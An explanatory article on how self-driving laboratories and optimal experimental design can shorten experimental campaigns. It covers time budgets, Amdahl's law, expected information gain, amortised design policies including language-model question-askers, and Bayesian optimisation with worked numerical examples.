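# Self-driving laboratories and optimal experimental design: how far computation can shorten experimental work

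## Where the time in an experimental campaign goes

In a self-driving laboratory, software selects experiments, automated equipment runs them, and the results feed the next selection without a person in each cycle. Optimal experimental design is the mathematics of choosing experiments, using a model of what each candidate might show to calculate which is most worth running. Researchers in chemistry, materials science and biology use both to reach an answer sooner. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, gathered published speedups for laboratory work that ranged from less than twofold to about a hundredfold. Such figures mean little unless we know which part of the work got faster and how much of the total time that part originally took.

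### One coating, start to finish

*A self-driving laboratory advances the Pareto front for material properties* (MacLeod, Parlane and colleagues, 2022) describes a campaign (a series of experiments aimed at one goal) to make thin palladium coatings that conduct electricity well and form at a low temperature. The method had previously needed 250 °C, which is too hot for many plastics. The metal forms in a small combustion reaction, and the recipe had four adjustable settings: the blend of two fuels, the ratio of fuel to oxidiser, the concentration of the solution and the oven temperature. The laboratory, named Ada, consists of two robot arms surrounded by instruments.

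For each sample, software picks the four values. The smaller arm pipettes stock solutions into a vial, checks the amounts on a balance, and drips 98 microlitres onto a glass slide, which takes about 20 seconds. After being photographed, the slide goes into a miniature oven that heats at 40 °C a minute to between 180 and 280 °C and holds that temperature for 450 seconds. A fan then cools the slide. The larger arm carries it to an X-ray microscope, which estimates the film's thickness by measuring a grid of 125 by 125 points at 50 milliseconds each, or 13 minutes in total. Back at the smaller arm, a four-pin probe measures conductance at 97 places. A program calculates conductivity from the thickness and conductance, discards outliers, updates a statistical model and picks the next four values.

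Ada got through about two samples an hour. Heating, holding and X-ray mapping took about 25 minutes of each half hour, so the mixing, carrying and computing had to fit around them. People still prepared the stock solutions and cleaned the slides, and they restocked the machine every 40 to 60 experiments, when it ran out of pipette tips, vials or glass. The study took 253 experiments, which at two an hour is a little over five days of running time.

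This kind of work is much slower by hand. The University of Chicago says each cycle of manual trial and error takes a day or more for a related method of making thin metal films. Chemistry may take up little of that time, since the sample can sit waiting for a free instrument or for someone to come in the next morning.

### What instant thinking would change

If every analysis and decision in a campaign finished as soon as its inputs existed, some steps would take no time, such as choosing the next recipe and interpreting the last result. These steps are thought-bound work. The other steps are world-bound work and would take as long as before. The oven would still hold for 450 seconds, the X-ray detector would still take 50 milliseconds per point, and a slide left on the bench at six in the evening would still be there at nine.

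DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, applies much the same thought experiment to science as a whole. He supposes that machines do nearly every computer-based scientific task better, faster and more cheaply than people, and asks what would then limit progress. He considers the objection that reasoning this good should also make experiments cheaper to choose and check. He replies that a limit remains wherever a task needs something that inference cannot supply: "An unmade measurement is unavailable to a model." This seems right, but it leaves open how many measurements a campaign needs, and DeBardeleben grants that a well-tested simulation can rule out many candidates before anyone makes them.

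Some fields require almost no work in the physical world. DeBardeleben gives the example of the degree–diameter problem in mathematics, which asks for the largest possible network given a cap on the links per node and on the steps between any two nodes. A public table tracks the records for 126 versions of the problem, and its log lists 192 record replacements across 80 of them between January and 7 October 2026. The historical log is incomplete, and DeBardeleben does not claim to have shown that AI caused the burst. But a computer can both propose a network and check it, so no step has to wait for a physical experiment.

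World-bound steps can still be shortened. Halving the resolution of Ada's X-ray map in each direction would cut the scan time to a quarter. Someone has to think of this change, but thinking of it faster would not make the scan any shorter.

### The time equation

The length of a campaign follows from a simple sum:

T = S + R(c + h + x)

- T is the total time.
- S is the set-up time, which the campaign pays once.
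- R is the number of rounds, a round being one pass of the loop: choose, run, measure, update.
- c is the time spent deciding in each round, including making sense of the last results.
- h is human handling and delay in each round: preparing, carrying, queueing, waiting for someone to turn up.
- x is the time that the physical experiment takes, measurement included.

A laboratory that runs a batch of B experiments at the same time in each round needs R = N/B rounds to run N experiments.

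S is easy to forget and can be large. For Ada it included building the robots and calibrating the X-ray signal against reference films of known thickness. In other fields it includes paperwork. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists legal agreements between universities and approvals for access to protected genomic data, which take many months.

The equation simplifies by assuming that all rounds are equally long, that no two overlap, and that a batch takes no longer than a single sample. The last assumption fails if the oven holds only one slide. Robots also do not reduce h to zero. In *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching*, a 2023 paper on a robotic paint-mixing set-up, the longest run without human help lasted 8 hours 12 minutes, including 3 hours 2 minutes spent moving samples.

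### Amdahl's law

What happens to T if only one of these terms shrinks? Computer engineers have a formula for this:

speedup = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the fraction of the original time spent on the part being improved, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. The rest takes as long as before, so the overall speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − p), however large s is.

The formula is named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, although the paper it is based on, Amdahl (1967), contains no equations. Amdahl argued against building computers from many processors working in parallel. About 40% of the instructions executed by computers of the day were data housekeeping, which had to run in sequence. He thought a specialised machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds, and concluded that housekeeping alone would limit the speedup to a factor of five to seven.

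In a hypothetical coating campaign, people run 100 experiments one at a time. Each experiment needs 4 hours of deciding, 12 hours of handling and delay, and 8 hours of physical process. Each round therefore takes 24 hours, and the campaign takes 100 days, excluding set-up. If deciding took no time, each round would still take 20 hours, and the campaign would take a little over 83 days. Amdahl's formula gives the same result, since with p = 4/24 and s infinite, the speedup is 1.2. Deciding ten times faster would shorten the campaign to 85 days, which is nearly all of the small gain available.

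The result depends heavily on p. Hebenstreit and colleagues consider a hypothetical 36-month biomedical project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of physical work. Speeding up the cognitive work a hundredfold shortens the project to about 12 months, a threefold gain. If the physical work also goes 25 times faster wherever biology allows, the project takes 3.6 months, 3 of which are spent on processes such as cell growth that they assume cannot be sped up. The eight senior researchers they surveyed put the cognitive share of their own projects higher, at 73%.

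That share probably overstates how much of the work is limited by thinking. Hebenstreit and colleagues count everything except the execution of experiments as cognitive, including peer review. Yet they also cite a study in which review took 17 weeks, and estimate that each reviewer spends about six hours a round. Instant thinking would remove those six hours, but not the rest of the 17 weeks, when the manuscript is waiting in a queue.

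### Four ways to save time

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, so the figure of 1.2 for the invented campaign assumes that all 100 experiments are run. It understates how much computation could shorten the campaign, because choosing experiments more carefully may reduce the number needed.

**Running fewer experiments** lowers N, and with it R. Since R multiplies everything in the bracket, each round avoided saves handling time and physical time as well as deciding time. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, write that their whole field presumes it is worth doing many calculations to plan better experiments. Adesiji, Balter and colleagues (2026), in *A modular approach to studying polymer processing using a self-driving lab*, set a limit of 20 experiments for tuning three settings of an automated airbrush to make films that change colour with the viewing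 angle. The first six experiments were spread across the range of settings, and a statistical model chose the other 14 one by one. The best film matched the strongest colour change that optical theory predicts for the material.

**Less handling** lowers h. Robots are the familiar way to do this, but poor scheduling also causes a good deal of delay, and software can reduce that directly. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) describes laboratories that run jobs in order of arrival whatever the state of the equipment, repeat set-up steps that several experiments could share, and wait out fixed periods that could have ended early. This waste matters more as ideas become easier to generate. A scientist might propose a handful of follow-up experiments in a week, while an AI agent can produce hundreds of variants in an hour, most of which would go untested. DeBardeleben imagines a search for a new material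 in which simulations narrow ten thousand candidates to forty, the programme picks six of those to make, and the instrument schedule has room for only two.

**Running more experiments in parallel** raises B, and so lowers R for the same N. A laboratory can also overlap its experiments by starting a new sample as soon as the first station is free. Wen, Zeitler and Rupnow (2023), in *Search Strategies for Self-driving Laboratories with Pending Experiments*, illustrate this with a coating laboratory that finishes nine experiments in the time that three would take one after another. The drawback is that the software must choose some experiments before it has the results of earlier ones, so its choices are worse. In their simulations, the search needed more experiments to find the best coating when there was more overlap.

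**Quicker substitutes for slow measurements** lower x. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) gives the example of using a quick hardness test in place of a tensile strength test within one family of alloys. The hardness test works as long as hardness and strength rise together, but it misleads when the metal breaks because of hidden pores. Hur and Lee are building a metal-printing laboratory around this idea and have not yet reported how much time it saves.

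Savings that act on different factors multiply. Halving both the number of rounds and the length of each round cuts the total time, excluding set-up, to a quarter. One saving can also undermine another, as when running experiments in parallel increases the number of experiments.

### Two lines of history

Statisticians were trying to reduce the number of experiments long before robots could run them. Huan and colleagues trace the field to Ronald Fisher and his collaborators, who in the early twentieth century designed agricultural trials that gave a sensitive test with a modest number of plots. Abraham Wald introduced a formal measure of a design's efficiency in 1943. In 1956 Dennis Lindley proposed judging an experiment by the information it is expected to yield, but this criterion required so much computation that it was largely impractical for decades. Laboratory automation began separately.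 *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) credits Jan Żytkow and colleagues with being the first to let an AI system control laboratory equipment directly, in 1990. The robot scientist Adam followed in the 2000s, and then Eve, which screened chemical compounds as possible drugs and used each set of results to choose the next. King regards Eve as the direct ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories, though he led the work on both robots and so is not a neutral judge. In *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, the chemical engineer Connor Coley (2026) calls the best current ones "fenced-in explorers" because they work quickly and reliably, but within a search space that people have defined.

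## Choosing the experiment expected to teach the most

Running fewer experiments depends on estimating beforehand how much we will learn from each one. Lindley's proposal to measure this as information grew into Bayesian experimental design. The experimenter supplies probabilities that express what they currently believe about the unknown, and a model that predicts the result of each possible experiment for any given value of the unknown. The rest is calculation, and the time it takes is part of c, the time spent deciding, in the time equation.

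### What one test is worth

Let θ stand for the unknown, d for the settings of a possible experiment and y for its result. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) starts from a prior, p(θ), which gives every possible value of θ a probability. It adds a model, p(y | θ, d), which gives the probability of each result for given values of θ and d. After the experiment, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each θ by the probability of the observed result under that θ, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The updated distribution, called the posterior, becomes the prior for the next experiment.

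Entropy measures the uncertainty in a distribution:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over all the possibilities. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and 1,024 equally likely possibilities have 10 bits, since halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. The information gained from an experiment is the drop in entropy from prior to posterior. Nobody knows the result in advance, so we average the drop over all the results that the model allows, weighting each by its probability. This average is the expected information gain:

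EIG(d) = H[p(θ)] − average over y of H[p(θ | y, d)]

Suppose a material changes phase at one of 1,024 equally likely temperatures, and a test at any temperature shows only whether the change happens above or below it. A test at the midpoint leaves 512 possibilities whatever the result, so entropy falls from 10 bits to 9 and the test yields 1 bit of information. A test just above the lowest temperature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of showing "below", which would identify the transition temperature and yield all 10 bits. Otherwise, 1,023 possibilities remain and the test yields 0.0014 bits. The average is about 0.011 bits, so the midpoint test yields about 90 times as much information on average, though both tests take the same time in the furnace.

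A second formula gives the same number:

EIG(d) = average over θ and y of [log₂ p(y | θ, d) − log₂ p(y | d)]

This is the mutual information between the result and the unknown. It equals our present uncertainty about the result, minus the uncertainty that would remain if we already knew θ. The subtraction matters because a result can be unpredictable and still useless. Tossing a coin in the laboratory has a very uncertain result, but knowing the phase-change temperature would not help anyone predict it, so the toss is worth nothing. Measurement noise lowers the value of a real test in the same way:

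| Test in the 1,024-temperature example | Expected information gain |
|---|---|
| Midpoint | 1 bit |
| A quarter of the way up | 0.81 bits |
| A sixteenth of the way up | 0.34 bits |
| Just above the lowest temperature | 0.011 bits |
| Midpoint, but the reading is wrong 10% of the time | 0.53 bits |
| Midpoint, but the reading is wrong 25% of the time | 0.19 bits |

Testing a fair distance from the midpoint loses little information. Noise has a larger effect, since if tests are wrong a quarter of the time, it takes more than five of them to learn what one reliable test would show.

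The best test splits the probability in half, not necessarily the range. If a chemist is 90% sure that the change happens within the lowest 128 temperatures, and considers each of those equally likely, a test at the middle of the whole range yields only 0.47 bits, while a test at about the 71st temperature yields one bit. Prior knowledge therefore saves experiments if it is right but otherwise misdirects them.

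Rainforth and colleagues point out that the unknown, θ, can also be a future prediction or the location of the best recipe, rather than a physical constant. Seeking the location of the best recipe is one route to Bayesian optimisation. A model may also contain quantities that affect the result but are not of interest, such as an instrument's noise level. The calculation then averages over them and counts only what the experiment would reveal about θ.

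### A robot chooses experiments on yeast

*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) describes an early physical test of this kind of selection. The robot had to rediscover what certain yeast genes do. Each strain lacked one gene needed to make a group of amino acids, so it could not grow on a basic medium. It might grow if the medium contained a compound it could no longer make. The pattern of compounds that restore growth shows which chemical step the missing gene controls. A logical model of the pathway predicted whether a strain would grow under each hypothesis about each gene.

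Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* describes a task with eight genes and nine compounds. The team allowed compounds singly or in pairs, which makes 45 mixtures per gene and 360 possible experiments. The robot could run one experiment on each of four genes every 48 hours, including about 6 hours of preparation and at least 24 hours of growth. Running all 360 would have taken more than 180 days. Simulations suggested that five rounds would settle most of the genes, so the team set a limit of five rounds, or 10 days.

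The team compared three strategies. One picked experiments at random, another always ran the cheapest experiment not yet done, and the robot's own strategy weighed price against information. *The Robot Scientist Project* (King, Young and colleagues, 2005) explains that the robot adds the price of each candidate experiment to the likely price of finishing the job afterwards, and runs the candidate with the lowest total. The price of finishing is estimated as the average price of an experiment times the bits of uncertainty expected to remain. If every experiment cost the same, this rule would come close to choosing the experiment with the highest expected information gain.

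The chemicals for the robot's strategy cost a third as much as those for the cheapest-first strategy and a hundredth as much as those for random choice. Aberystwyth University lists relative prices from 10 for the cheapest compound to 9,375 for the most expensive, which is in one in five of the permitted mixtures. Random choice will soon select one of those mixtures, which probably accounts for much of the hundredfold difference. Every strategy had the same five rounds and the yeast grew no faster under any of them, so the experiments were not a hundred times faster. King and colleagues did find that the robot's strategy also reached a given accuracy in fewer rounds.

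The 2004 paper compared the robot with nine graduate computer scientists and biologists, and the best of them needed about as many rounds as the robot, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison teaching slides that quote the paper. The test supports the modest claim that, on a small and well-understood problem, a formula can choose experiments about as well as a skilled person, without taking up that person's time.

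King uses the name Adam for the work from 2004 onwards, but the robot in this test was simpler than the later Adam. People moved its plates in and out of the incubators. Its growth readings had about 25% noise, mostly because it stood in a non-sterile room and the plates contaminated one another. In 2005 King and colleagues had a fully automated replacement on order for £450,000.

### Older criteria and the guess they need

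The yeast robot could sum over every possible case because it had a short list of hypotheses and only two possible results per experiment. Most measurements give a number on a continuous scale, and the unknowns are often numbers too. Statisticians have an older tool for these problems, the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how strongly the probabilities of different results respond to small changes in the unknown parameters. The stronger the response, the more precisely the data can determine the parameters. In a linear model, the inverse of F gives the variances and covariances of the standard estimates.

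To rank experiments, the experimenter has to reduce each one's matrix F to a single number. A-optimality minimises the sum of the variances, which is the trace of F⁻¹. D-optimality maximises the determinant of F, which shrinks the volume of the region that plausibly contains all the parameters. These criteria are collectively called alphabetic optimality, and Huan and colleagues trace their letter names to the statistician Jack Kiefer in 1958.

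These criteria work well for linear models, where F depends on the settings of the experiment and not on the parameters. In a nonlinear model, F depends on both. Suppose a substance decays as e^(−kt) and we want to find the rate k from one measurement at time t, with the same noise at all times. The Fisher information is proportional to (t e^(−kt))², which peaks at t = 1/k, so the best time to measure depends on the rate we are trying to find. If our guess for k is ten times too high, we measure too early and get about a sixteenth of the maximum information. If it is ten times too low, we measure when almost none of the substance is left and get almost no information.

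Rainforth and colleagues, who developed several of the newer methods they review, list the usual workarounds. One can use a simpler model, which introduces errors, plug in a best guess of the unknown parameters and ignore its uncertainty, or average the criterion over a prior, which arguably makes the method Bayesian already. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (Lejeune Herman, Strouwen and colleagues, 2026) adds that D-optimal designs aim at precise estimates under one assumed model, whereas screening experiments have to find out which of many factors matter at all. Expected information gain can directly target whether each factor matters.

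### The cost of the calculation

The advantages of expected information gain come at a computational price. The formula contains p(y | d), the probability of a result averaged over every possible value of θ, and for most models nobody can write this down. The basic remedy is nested Monte Carlo, which replaces both averages with random samples:

EIG(d) ≈ (1/N) Σₙ log₂ [ p(yₙ | θₙ, d) / ((1/M) Σₘ p(yₙ | θ′ₘ, d)) ]

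The program draws a possible true value θₙ from the prior and simulates a result yₙ. It then compares the probability of that result under θₙ with its average probability under M other values drawn from the prior. It does this N times and averages the comparisons, where N counts simulated results, not real experiments. The program must recompute the average over M values for every simulated result, so the amount of computation, C, is N times M.

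The mean squared error of the estimate is proportional to a/N + b/M², where a and b are constants. The best use of a given amount of computing keeps the two terms in balance, so N should grow as M². The computing required, C, then grows as M³, and the mean squared error falls as 1/M², or C^(−2/3). The typical error is the square root of this, C^(−1/3), so a tenfold gain in accuracy takes a thousand times as much computing. Ordinary Monte Carlo, which has no inner average, has a typical error of C^(−1/2), so the same gain takes only a hundred times as much.

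With N = 10,000 and M = 100, scoring one candidate takes a million evaluations of the model, or about 17 minutes at a millisecond each. Comparing 100 candidates would take 28 hours on a single processor, long enough for the coating laboratory Ada to make about 55 samples. This work is thought-bound, because more processors would shorten the wait.

Rainforth and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the computation. If an experiment has only a few possible results, as in the yeast test, the program can list them all, which removes the nesting. Multilevel Monte Carlo combines many rough estimates that take little computation with a few corrections that take much more, chosen so that the bias cancels out. This restores the ordinary rate of C^(−1/2). Variational methods fit an approximation to p(y | d) once and reuse it for every simulated result, so the computation for the two steps adds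 instead of multiplying. In theory they reach the same rate, but in practice the quality of the approximation limits their accuracy. Some of these approximations can only overestimate the information gain and others can only underestimate it, so running one of each brackets the true value.

Bad candidates also don't need to be scored accurately. Gradient methods start from some settings, estimate roughly which small change would raise the information gain, make that change and repeat. This works well for temperatures and concentrations, which vary smoothly, but is harder when choosing between solvents.

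### Looking further than one experiment

The simplest way to run a campaign is to carry out the experiment with the highest expected information gain, update the probabilities and choose again. This strategy is greedy because it considers only the next result. In the phase-change example, it does as well as any plan that looks further ahead, because each experiment halves the remaining possibilities.

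A greedy program can choose badly when one experiment makes another useful. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the instrument's wires are crossed, which would swap "above" and "below". Then neither a midpoint test nor a wiring check reveals anything about the phase change by itself, but together they provide a full bit. The program would pass over both in favour of any test that provides a hundredth of a bit.

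Expected information gains add up over a sequence of experiments, so the best plan maximises the expected total for the whole campaign. That plan is hard to find because the number of possible sequences of experiments and results grows exponentially. With 20 candidate experiments and two possible results each, every step multiplies the number by 40, and five steps make about 100 million.

### Policies trained in advance

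A design policy, which is a rule that maps past results directly to the next experiment, avoids this search during the campaign because the computing needed to find a good rule is done beforehand. Huan and Marzouk proposed such policies in 2016, but theirs still required recomputing the posterior after each result. Deep Adaptive Design, introduced in 2021 and included in Foster's thesis, *Variational, Monte Carlo and Policy-Based Approaches to Bayesian Experimental Design* (2021), removes that step. Its neural network maps the list of past settings and results directly to the next settings.

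Training happens entirely in simulation. The program draws a true value θ₀ from the prior and lets the untrained network choose every experiment in a simulated campaign. It also draws L decoys, which are other values from the same prior, and computes a score:

score = log₂ [ p(history | θ₀) / average of p(history | θᵢ) over θ₀ and the L decoys ]

The score is high when the results fit the truth much better than they fit the decoys. The program repeatedly adjusts the network to raise the score over many simulated campaigns. Because the score covers the whole campaign, the network can learn sequences in which an early step pays off later. The average score never exceeds the true information gain, and with L decoys no score can exceed log₂(L + 1), so scoring a policy that should learn 10 bits requires at least 1,023 decoys.

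In the time equation, this moves computing from the deciding time c to the set-up time S. A laboratory that repeats the same kind of experiment can spread that set-up time over many campaigns.

Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu (2026) tested such a policy in *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments*. For an electric motor, the policy chose each input in 24 microseconds, against 7.4 milliseconds for a method that recalculates at each step. They also simulated 14-hour bioreactor runs in which the policy set the feed rate every hour to help estimate two constants that govern how fast the microbes grow. Over 5,000 runs, its errors were about 30% smaller than those of the best plan fixed in advance. If errors shrink with the square root of the number of measurements, as they often do, the fixed plan would need about twice as many measurements to match it. In 10 of the runs, misleading early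 readings led the policy to shut off the feed, which resulted in a poor estimate. The researchers attributed this to too little training.

For most laboratory work, choosing experiments well matters more than choosing them quickly. Saving seven milliseconds helps when controlling a motor but makes no practical difference when yeast has to grow for a day. King and colleagues mention a much faster experiment, tuning laser pulses to steer chemical reactions, in which one trial takes about a second. A few minutes of calculation per round would then take up nearly all of the campaign's time.

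Later work has addressed weaknesses of these policies, including their difficulty with settings that come in discrete steps. Lejeune Herman and colleagues trained a policy for screening, where each factor is either high or low, so 12 factors make 4,096 combinations. The network tended to repeat the same combination, so they added a penalty during training to reduce this. In simulations, the policy matched or beat the best fixed Bayesian design, and the gain was largest when the budget was small relative to the number of factors.

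Another weakness is that a policy remains tied to the prior it was trained on, so a clinician with pilot data cannot give it that data. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a network that accepts such knowledge as extra input and filters out whatever conflicts with the results so far. On four benchmarks, good outside knowledge sped up information gain in the early rounds, and bad outside knowledge did little harm. A policy of the 2021 kind also picks experiments without calculating what their results imply, which leaves the final analysis undone. *JADAI* (Bracher, Kühmichel and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network alongside the policy to supply the posterior after every step.

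### Policies inside language models

All of these methods need a prior and a model written in mathematical form. Both are hard to write when the experiments are questions in ordinary language, such as those a doctor asks a patient. Researchers have therefore tried to get them from large language models, usually testing the approach on the game Twenty Questions, where the hidden object is θ, each question is an experiment, and the answer is its result.

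BED-LLM, a method from 2025, does the calculation during the game. At each turn, the language model lists possible objects and candidate questions and estimates how each object would answer each question. The program then asks the question with the highest expected information gain. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) instead trained two language models in advance, rewarding them for informative questions and correct guesses. The 7-billion-parameter model more than doubled its success rate, while the 14-billion-parameter model gained only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. Both played 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM, but BED-LLM had the higher success rate in two of the four comparisons.

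Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, trained a small model to reason in writing before asking each question. They calculated the reward over a fixed list of 200 animals, using a larger model, GPT-5, to estimate the probability that each animal would get a "yes", "no" or "maybe". This kept the small model's own unreliable estimates out of the reward. A game took the trained model 38.9 seconds, against 2,376 seconds for BED-LLM. The trained model also solved more games about plants, celebrities and countries than the untrained model, although it had not trained on any of these categories. Without training, the model solved fewer games when it reasoned before asking. The choice of prior also mattered, since a version trained only on mammals did badly on other animals.

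Most of this training rewarded the model only for the next answer. Kriz and colleagues instead rewarded it over two steps, in a task designed to penalize looking only one step ahead. The model learned to ask for background facts that were useless on their own but made later questions more informative. The benefit of looking ahead was smaller in Twenty Questions.

They also tried the approach on simulated medical consultations. After training on a version of the game with diseases as the hidden objects, the model asked a simulated patient five questions, and GPT-5 made a diagnosis from the answers. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% in dermatology and from 84.8% to 90.2% in specialties outside the training set. These gains amount to four more correct diagnoses out of 95 and five more out of 92, so they could be due to chance. Hartmann and colleagues tested models with no medical training on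 the same benchmark and found a gain of 0.9 percentage points for the smaller model and almost none for the larger.

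## Searching for the best recipe with a statistical model

Most self-driving laboratories look for the best recipe and do not need to know how every other recipe would turn out, so an experiment can reduce uncertainty and still not be worth running. Suppose a chemist has reached a 70% yield and is sure that below 60 °C the reaction yields between 5% and 40%. Measuring at 50 °C would remove a lot of uncertainty about the effect of temperature, but it would do little to help find a recipe that beats 70%.

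Expected information gain can guide the search for the best recipe if the unknown is defined as which recipe is best, but most laboratories use Bayesian optimisation, which is simpler to calculate. It repeatedly updates a surrogate model, a statistical stand-in for the experiment that is quick to compute, and runs whichever experiment scores highest on a formula called the acquisition function. Torresi and Friederich (2025), in *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs*, describe it as the most widely adopted method for steering these laboratories, because it copes with noisy results and needs few experiments.

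### One campaign, step by step

A campaign starts with a few experiments chosen without a model, because there is no data yet to fit one. Torresi and Friederich use 2(D + 1) experiments, where D is the number of adjustable settings, and spread them evenly over the permitted ranges. By this rule, the coating laboratory Ada, with four settings, would begin with 10.

The program then fits the surrogate model, which is usually a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process treats the results of all possible recipes as random quantities with a joint normal distribution, so measuring one recipe shifts the predictions for the others. The size of the shift depends on the kernel, a function that turns the distance between two recipes into a correlation between their results. A common kernel for a single setting is:

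correlation = exp(−d²/2ℓ²)

Here d is the distance between the two settings and ℓ is the length scale. Suppose the model starts by predicting a yield of 50% at every temperature, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the first experiment, at 100 °C, gives 70%. If ℓ is 20 °C, the correlation between 100 °C and 110 °C is 0.88. The prediction at 110 °C rises to 50 + 0.88 × 20, or about 68%, and its standard deviation falls to 20 × √(1 − 0.88²), or about 9 points. At 140 °C the correlation is only 0.14, so the prediction is 53% with a standard deviation of nearly 20, almost the same as before the experiment.

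The length scale is therefore an assumption about smoothness. If ℓ were 5 °C, the measurement at 100 °C would barely help predict the result at 110 °C, and covering the range would take many more experiments. Programs usually estimate ℓ from the data, separately for each setting, so a setting that barely affects the result gets a long length scale and needs little exploring. With only ten results, this estimate can be badly wrong. The kernel also assumes that the result varies smoothly everywhere, so it poorly describes a reaction that fails abruptly once a salt drops out of solution.

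Next, the acquisition function scores the candidates. A standard choice is expected improvement, the average amount by which a result would beat the best so far, counting any result that falls short as zero:

EI = σ[ZΦ(Z) + φ(Z)], where Z = (μ − best so far)/σ

μ and σ are the model's prediction and its standard deviation. φ(Z) is the height of the standard normal curve at Z, and Φ(Z) is the area under the curve to the left of Z. With a best yield so far of 70%, two candidates might compare like this:

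| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted yield | 72% | 65% |
| Standard deviation | 2 points | 15 points |
| Z | 1 | −0.33 |
| Chance of beating 70% | 84% | 37% |
| Average gain if it does | 2.6 points | 10.3 points |
| Expected improvement | 2.2 points | 3.8 points |

The program runs B, although B will probably be worse than what the chemist already has. A is very likely to give a small gain, while B has a reasonable chance of a large one, and a failure uses up only one experiment. If B yields 55%, the model's predictions for similar recipes become lower and less uncertain, and A may then have the highest score.

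Other acquisition functions strike this balance differently. Upper confidence bound scores each candidate as μ + κσ, where the user picks κ. In this example, any κ above about 0.54 favours B. Thompson sampling draws one random curve from the surrogate model and selects the experiment at that curve's peak. Because each draw gives a different curve, the method also suits laboratories that run several experiments at once.

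The loop of scoring, running and updating continues until the campaign reaches its target, uses up its budget, or finds no candidate with enough expected improvement to justify another experiment. The last rule is reliable only if the model is accurate. If the length scale is too long, the model will underestimate the uncertainty in untested regions, and the campaign may stop too early.

Noise also makes it harder to pick the best recipe at the end. The highest measured yield is probably due in part to luck. In simulations with noise, Torresi and Friederich consistently got better recipes by choosing the tested recipe with the highest predicted yield rather than the highest measured yield.

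### Active learning and random sampling

In active learning, a learning algorithm chooses which data points to measure, usually to improve a model's predictions. The simplest version measures wherever the surrogate model is least certain. It would choose a candidate with a predicted yield of 20% and a standard deviation of 16 points over both A and B, even though that candidate has almost no chance of beating 70%.

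This makes sense if the model itself is the goal. Kavalsky, Hegde and colleagues (2023), in *By how much can closed-loop frameworks accelerate computational materials discovery?*, treat the two aims as separate sources of speedup. One is a guided search for the pair of metals whose surface binds carbon monoxide with the ideal strength, and the other is collecting enough quantum-mechanical calculations to train a model that can replace them. Such a model has to be accurate for every candidate someone might later ask about, including the bad ones.

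Measuring at the point of greatest uncertainty often gains little over a plan fixed in advance. In a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, the standard deviation at each point depends on where the laboratory has measured, not on the results. The rule therefore spreads experiments out much as an even grid would, and the laboratory could list them all before starting. Choosing each experiment in light of earlier results helps more when the program is still learning the kernel, or when some regions are much noisier than others.

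Random sampling can be enough to find a good recipe. If one recipe in 20 is acceptable, 45 random experiments have a 90% chance of including at least one. Random sampling also does as well as Bayesian optimisation when the surrogate model has too little data to predict anything. In one of Torresi and Friederich's simulations, of a three-stage process with seven settings, standard Bayesian optimisation did no better than random sampling.

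### Several goals and hard limits

Many campaigns have more than one goal. Ada's coatings had to conduct well and form at a low temperature, and improving one can make the other worse. The answer is then the Pareto front, the set of recipes that can't be improved on one goal without doing worse on another.

To score candidates, the program needs a single measure of progress on the whole front. The usual choice is hypervolume, which for two goals is the area that the front covers on a graph. Suppose the front consists of one recipe with 60% yield and 70% purity and another with 40% yield and 90% purity. Measured from zero, they cover a combined area of 5,000. A new recipe with 50% yield and 80% purity would add 100, although it doesn't beat either of them on both yield and purity. The acquisition function is then the expected increase in hypervolume.

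For a hard limit, such as a maximum pressure, a second model can predict whether each candidate will stay within it. The program multiplies each candidate's expected improvement by the probability that it will stay within the limit. If B had a 50% chance of breaking the limit, its score would fall from 3.8 to 1.9, and A would win if it were certain to stay within the limit. Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, point out that the experimenter chooses whether to treat a measured quantity as a goal or a limit. Their software first looks only for a recipe that satisfies the limits, and starts to optimise once it has found one.

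### Abandoning a sample halfway

Standard Bayesian optimisation treats an experiment as a single step with a result at the end, but many experiments have several stages. A perovskite solar cell needs an electrode, a layer to transport charge and the perovskite layer, and nobody can measure its efficiency until the device is finished. A visibly poor early layer might be reason enough to stop before finishing the device.

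Torresi and Friederich's method fits a separate Gaussian process to each stage. Each model takes as input the settings for its own stage and the measurements from the previous one, and the program carries the uncertainty through to the final result. The program also keeps an inventory of half-finished samples. In each round, it calculates the expected improvement in the final result from advancing each stored sample or starting a new one, then chooses the option with the highest value. Unpromising samples stay in the inventory, so the laboratory doesn't spend time finishing them.

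The method was tested on existing datasets of molecules, where each molecule had a first measurement that took few resources and a final one that took many. Two of the four tasks looked for molecules with low electronic energy levels. Their first stage was a standard quantum calculation, and their second was a refinement estimated to take ten times as much computation. The third task looked for molecules that dissolve poorly in water, using a quick computed property as a guide. In these three tasks, the method found a molecule in the top 1% with half the budget that standard Bayesian optimisation needed. The fourth task used simulations to guide a search for molecules that interact strongly with water. The method did not match that result there, but it still beat the alternatives.

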